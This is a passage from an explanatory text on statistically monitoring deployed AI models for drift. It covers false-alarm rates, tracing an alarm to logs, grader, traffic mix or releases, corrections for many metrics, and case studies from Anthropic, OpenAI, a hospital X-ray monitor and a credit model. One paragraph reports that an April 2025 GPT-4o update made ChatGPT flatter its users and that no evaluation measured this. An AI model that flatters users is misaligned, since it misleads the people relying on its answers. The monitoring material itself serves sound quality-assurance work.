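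## From an alarm to a cause

An alarm means that the metric series departed from its reference by more than ordinary fluctuation would usually explain, provided the test's assumptions hold. Some alarms are false even when those assumptions hold. In the running example, testing successive 60-hour blocks gives about seven false alarms a year. If the system really drifts three times a year and the test has 80 per cent power, it also gives about 2.4 correct alarms, so about a quarter of alarms are real. Requiring a second alarm in the next block raises that share to about 84 per cent but delays confirmation by 2.5 days.

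If the change is real, the model is only one possible cause. Starting with the logs and the grader makes sense because those checks take little effort and an error in either would distort all the later checks.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Logging or missing data | Compare the number of logged outputs with the number the servers sent | The counts diverge when the metric changes |
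| Grader | Grade stored reference outputs again with the current grader | Old outputs get new scores |
| Traffic mix | Reweight the monitoring window to the reference mix | The difference shrinks or disappears |
| Release or configuration | Compare the estimated change time with the change log, then undo the change | The metric returns to its old level |
| Model | Send the same probes to the archived and current versions | Only the current version does worse |

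### Logs, grader and traffic

Suppose long conversations make up 10 per cent of outputs and break policy 14 per cent of the time, while the rest do so 4 per cent of the time. The overall rate is 5 per cent. If the logger starts to drop long conversations, the recorded rate falls to 4 per cent, although users receive the same answers as before. If a share m of outputs is missing and the recorded rate is r, the true rate lies between (1-m)r and (1-m)r + m, which here is 3.6 to 13.6 per cent. That range is too wide to be useful, so the operator has to recover the missing data.

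Regrading applies two versions of the grader to the same text, so the model cannot cause any difference. Suppose the old grader marked 100 of 2,000 reference outputs as violations and the current one marks 124. That would explain the whole rise from 5 to 6.2 in the running example. Only the outputs on which the two verdicts differ carry information. If 36 changed from clean to violation and 12 the other way, then

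z = (36 - 12) / √(36 + 12) = 3.5

which is strong evidence that the grader changed. Treating the two sets of verdicts as independent samples would give a z of only 1.65. Regrading can still miss a change that affects only new kinds of output, so an operator who has kept the old grader should also run it on recent outputs.

For the traffic mix, the operator combines the current rate r_j of each type of request with that type's share w_j in the reference:

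adjusted rate = Σ w_j r_j

In the earlier example, medical and programming questions each made up half of the reference. Suppose 60 per cent of questions in the monitoring window are medical, with a violation rate of 9.6 per cent, and 40 per cent are about programming, with a rate of 1.1 per cent. The overall rate is 6.2 per cent, but the adjusted rate, which weights the two types equally as in the reference, is 5.35 per cent. The change in mix accounts for 0.85 points of the 1.2-point rise, and the remaining 0.35 points are only about one standard error. Reweighting works poorly when a type has almost vanished. If programming questions fell to 5 per cent of traffic, the adjusted rate would be about as precise as an unweighted rate from a fifth as many outputs.

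### Matching the change to the log

The operator can compare the change time that the GLR estimates with the change log. In large samples, the 95 per cent interval for that time extends to either side by roughly

11 × long-run variance / δ²

where δ is the size of the shift. The long-run variance in the running example is 6.25, so a rise of 1.2 points can be dated only to within about 48 hours either way, and a rise of 3 points to within about 8 hours. A sudden jump is somewhat easier to date, because the first residual shows all of it. If a team ships a change every five days on average, at random times, a four-day interval contains at least one of them 55 per cent of the time. For a small shift, a match with the log is therefore weak evidence.

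A suspected cause is much more convincing if its timing matches the end of an episode as well as the start. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a notice from Anthropic about a fault in Claude Opus 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours, from 17:30 UTC on 25 August 2025 to 02:00 on 28 August. The cause was a rollout of the inference stack, the software that runs the model, and Anthropic then reversed the rollout. A CUSUM like the one in the running example takes about 28 hours to detect a rise of one standard deviation, which is about half the duration of this fault.

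The log can also lead an engineer to the wrong change. Anthropic's routing error affected few requests until the load-balancing change of 29 August 2025. An accurate change time would have pointed to the load balancer, although the bug was in the routing logic. Complaints did spike that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change, which looked routine. A log of model releases alone would not have listed the load-balancing change. The 2026 study of an interviewing agent found its largest shift at a time when its log was empty.

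### Testing the model itself

The operator can send the same probe prompts to the archived and current versions of the model within the same hour, using the same tools and servers. If both do worse than the archived version did before release, something in the environment has changed. If only the current version does worse, the model is the likely cause. If neither does, the fault may affect only requests that the probes do not cover.

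Customers of a hosted model often have no archived version to run. A fixed version name does not solve this, because providers can alter batching, numerical precision, safety layers or routing without changing the name, as Żatuchin notes. These customers may be able to show only that the vendor's service changed.

Even a developer with full access may not find one cause. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent. The company's main product metrics had shown no immediate sign of a problem. A dedicated team spent a week proposing causes and testing them one at a time:

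- Evaluations on each type of hardware found slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI removed.
- Evaluations of successive versions of the client software, and of two months of prompt changes, found no decline.
- A comparison of the raw input sent to the model over several months found two extra newline characters, which had no effect on performance.
- A bug in how the system restricted the model's output made it switch languages in mid-sentence, in less than 0.25 per cent of sessions.
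- More sessions had become long enough for Codex to summarise the conversation and start afresh, and performance fell with each such summary.

The last finding is that people changed how they used the product, which then affected its quality. Tibo concludes that several small problems and shifts in usage probably explain the complaints, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

### Why developers' evaluations missed real faults

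In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic says that three overlapping bugs were hard to diagnose partly because it relied on noisy evaluations. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation. One bug could make a prompt fail on one request and work on the next. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults.

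Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a second case, from spring 2026, in which users thought the model had got worse but the faults were in the products built around it.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after an hour's pause | 26 March | 10 April |
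| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April |

Probes sent directly to the model would have found nothing, because the developer interface was unaffected. Probes sent through the product would have missed the second fault unless they included an hour's pause. Two unrelated experiments also hid this fault from Anthropic's own staff. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop, but only when engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed the prompt's lines one at a time.

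OpenAI had a different problem with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. A more powerful drift test would not have helped, because there was no series of sycophancy scores to test.

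### Many metrics at once

Tracking more metrics closes such gaps but produces more false alarms. If an operator tests 20 independent metrics daily at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 - 0.99^20 = 0.18

or about 66 days a year. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of metrics, so each test runs at 0.05 per cent and the combined rate is at most 1 per cent a day. The limit for a single metric rises from 2.58 to 3.48 standard errors. With the 60-hour window of the running example, the smallest shift that the test detects with 80 per cent power grows from 1.2 to 1.5 points.

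The Bonferroni guarantee holds whatever the correlation between the metrics, but positive correlation makes the correction stricter than necessary. If every pair of metrics has a correlation of 0.8, the uncorrected tests give a false alarm on about 6 per cent of days instead of 18, and the corrected tests on 0.4 per cent instead of 1. False alarms also tend to occur together. On days with at least one uncorrected false alarm, about three metrics signal on average, so three simultaneous alarms are not three independent pieces of evidence.

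False-discovery control limits the expected share of false alarms among the metrics that signal. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with q/20, the second with 2q/20 and so on, where q is the permitted share. It flags every metric up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. Suppose q is 1 per cent and the five smallest p-values are 0.0003, 0.0008, 0.0012, 0.0019 and 0.004. The limits are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020 and 0.0025, so the procedure flags four metrics, whereas Bonferroni flags one. If nothing has changed, every alarm is false, and the chance of any alarm is at most q, as with Bonferroni. The guarantee holds for independent metrics and some forms of positive dependence. To allow for arbitrary correlations, an operator with 20 metrics has to divide q by 3.6.

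A joint test uses the correlation instead of merely tolerating it. A vector autoregressive (VAR) model predicts each metric from the past values of all of them, and the likelihood-ratio statistic becomes

Λ = N ln|S_pooled| - n0 ln|S_0| - n1 ln|S_1|

where |S| is the determinant of the residuals' covariance matrix. With one lag and k metrics, the test imposes k + k² + k(k+1)/2 restrictions. That is 18 for three metrics but 630 for 20, for which 60 deployment hours supply only 1,200 numbers. Candelon and Lütkepohl's warning about excess false alarms in such systems applies here, so the full test is realistic only for a handful of metrics.

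A joint test of the averages alone needs less data. If the errors in two metrics' averages correlate at 0.8 and both averages rise by two standard errors, the joint statistic is 4.4, well below its 1 per cent limit of 9.2, because two such metrics often rise together. If one rises by two standard errors and the other falls by two, the statistic is 40. Neither Bonferroni nor false-discovery control distinguishes the two cases. When 20 independent metrics all shift by 1.2 standard errors, the joint test detects the change about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for Bonferroni. But if only one metric shifts, it has to shift by about 5.3 standard errors for the joint test to detect it 80 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 for Bonferroni.

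Releases often move many metrics together. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports on OpenAI's update of 29 October 2026 to GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Answers to health questions became about 12 per cent shorter, and factual errors increased on all six of OpenAI's measures. Four health scores fell, and a mental-health score dropped from 51.7 to 48.7, with a standard error of about 1 for the new version. If the old score had the same standard error and the two scores' errors were independent, the drop is 2.2 standard errors of the difference. That would be significant at the 5 per cent level on its own, but not after a Bonferroni correction for the five scores. The four health scores come from variants of one benchmark, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent scores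 would be.

None of these corrections fixes p-values that ignore autocorrelation. When the variance factor is 4, as at φ = 0.6, an ordinary t-test computes a standard error half the true size, so the Bonferroni limit of 3.48 standard errors is really 1.74. At least one of 20 independent metrics would then give a false alarm on about 82 per cent of days.

### A hospital's X-ray monitor

Another approach is to merge all the metrics into one score. In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) tested this on 90,581 chest X-ray examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital. They monitored a neural network that looks for nine findings, such as an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). The reference data covered October to December 2019, and the monitoring ran from January 2020 to June 2021.

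The MMC+ score is recalculated each day by comparing the latest 30 days with the reference. It averages the shifts in the image metadata, the images' appearance and the model's outputs, each measured in units of the standard deviation among 30-day stretches of the reference. An earlier version, described in *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022), used significance tests, but their p-values were noisy. In the newer study, Bonferroni-corrected p-values also often crossed their limit when no substantial shift had occurred. Merkow and colleagues attribute this to large samples, in which trivial differences become significant. Dependence between examinations may also have contributed, since they came from only 60,062 patients.

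The alarm threshold comes from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and variance:

T = √((1 - p) / p)

For a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent per window, T is 9.95, which Merkow and colleagues rounded to 10. The inequality doesn't require independent windows, but it does require the correct mean and variance, and a three-month reference contains only three non-overlapping 30-day windows to estimate them from. The study does not correct for the overlap between windows or for autocorrelation. The high threshold leaves a lot of room for error, but a single component would have to move by 30 standard deviations to cause an alarm on its own.

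Massachusetts declared a COVID-19 emergency on 10 March 2020. MMC+ rose steeply in the middle of that month and stayed high. The reported counts of missed windows imply that it crossed the threshold about 27 days after the declaration. None of the 234 earlier windows caused an alarm, but at most 69 of them ended after the reference period. Those windows contain little more than three separate months of data in total.

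Merkow and colleagues tracked the AUROC to see whether the alarm coincided with worse performance. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with a finding higher than a random patient without it. The table shows how often the AUROC stayed within three standard deviations of its reference average.

| Finding | MMC+ below 10 | MMC+ at 10 or above | AUROC during the pandemic |
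|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 71% | 5% | fell |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% | rose from May 2020 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 91% | 39% | rose slightly |
| Edema | 85% | 81% | moved both ways |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 100% | 100% | varied widely throughout |

The alarm therefore coincided with changed performance for most findings, but the change was often an improvement. The comparison also rests on a single event, since nearly all the high scores came after the pandemic began. Even in windows with scores below the threshold, the AUROC for cardiomegaly was outside its range 29 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for a normally distributed variable with the correct standard deviation. The range was probably too narrow, as would happen if overlapping windows from one quarter understate ordinary fluctuation.

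Merkow and colleagues suggest that cardiomegaly detection declined because more X-rays were taken from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. The share of such X-rays began to rise in about June 2020, from under 20 to over 40 per cent. This explanation is plausible, but they also report that nearly all the performance measures began to change in mid-March, before this shift. Computing the AUROC separately for each type of view would show how much of the decline the mix of views explains. The grader is another possible cause, because a language model extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and radiologists may have written those reports differently during the pandemic.

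### Ten years of loan applications

Credit models pose a harder problem because lenders learn only after a year or more whether a borrower repays. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) trained a simple model on loans that the American company Lending Club made in 2008 and applied it to later loans, about 1.37 million in all. Four monitors compared each later year with 2008 without using repayment data. Two used the Population Stability Index, with an alarm at 0.25.

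| Year | PSI of the model's scores | PSI of the applicants' data | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.014 | 0.506 | 13% |
| 2011 | 0.243 | 1.402 | 15% |
| 2013 | 1.029 | 1.890 | 16% |
| 2018 | 0.759 | 1.958 | 25% |

The population clearly changed, but these results do not show that the model became worse. Defaults nearly doubled, so the borrowers may have been riskier and the model may have correctly given them higher risk scores. The yearly results include no measure of accuracy that would settle this.

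The study does not handle serial correlation either. Its yearly windows do not overlap, but it compares the PSI with fixed cutoffs. Its single reference year, 2008, cannot show how much ordinary years differ. The study also multiplies the evidence from successive years into a cumulative score, which reached 26.7 by 2018, above its limit of 20. Because the score compares every year with 2008, it counts one lasting change again each year. Solozobov describes the score as a heuristic.

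Solozobov also artificially changed up to 25 per cent of the repayment outcomes but not the applicants' data. All four monitors gave the same readings as before because none of them uses outcomes. A lender whose monitors raise no alarm still has to check a sample of loans with known outcomes to find out whether the model works.
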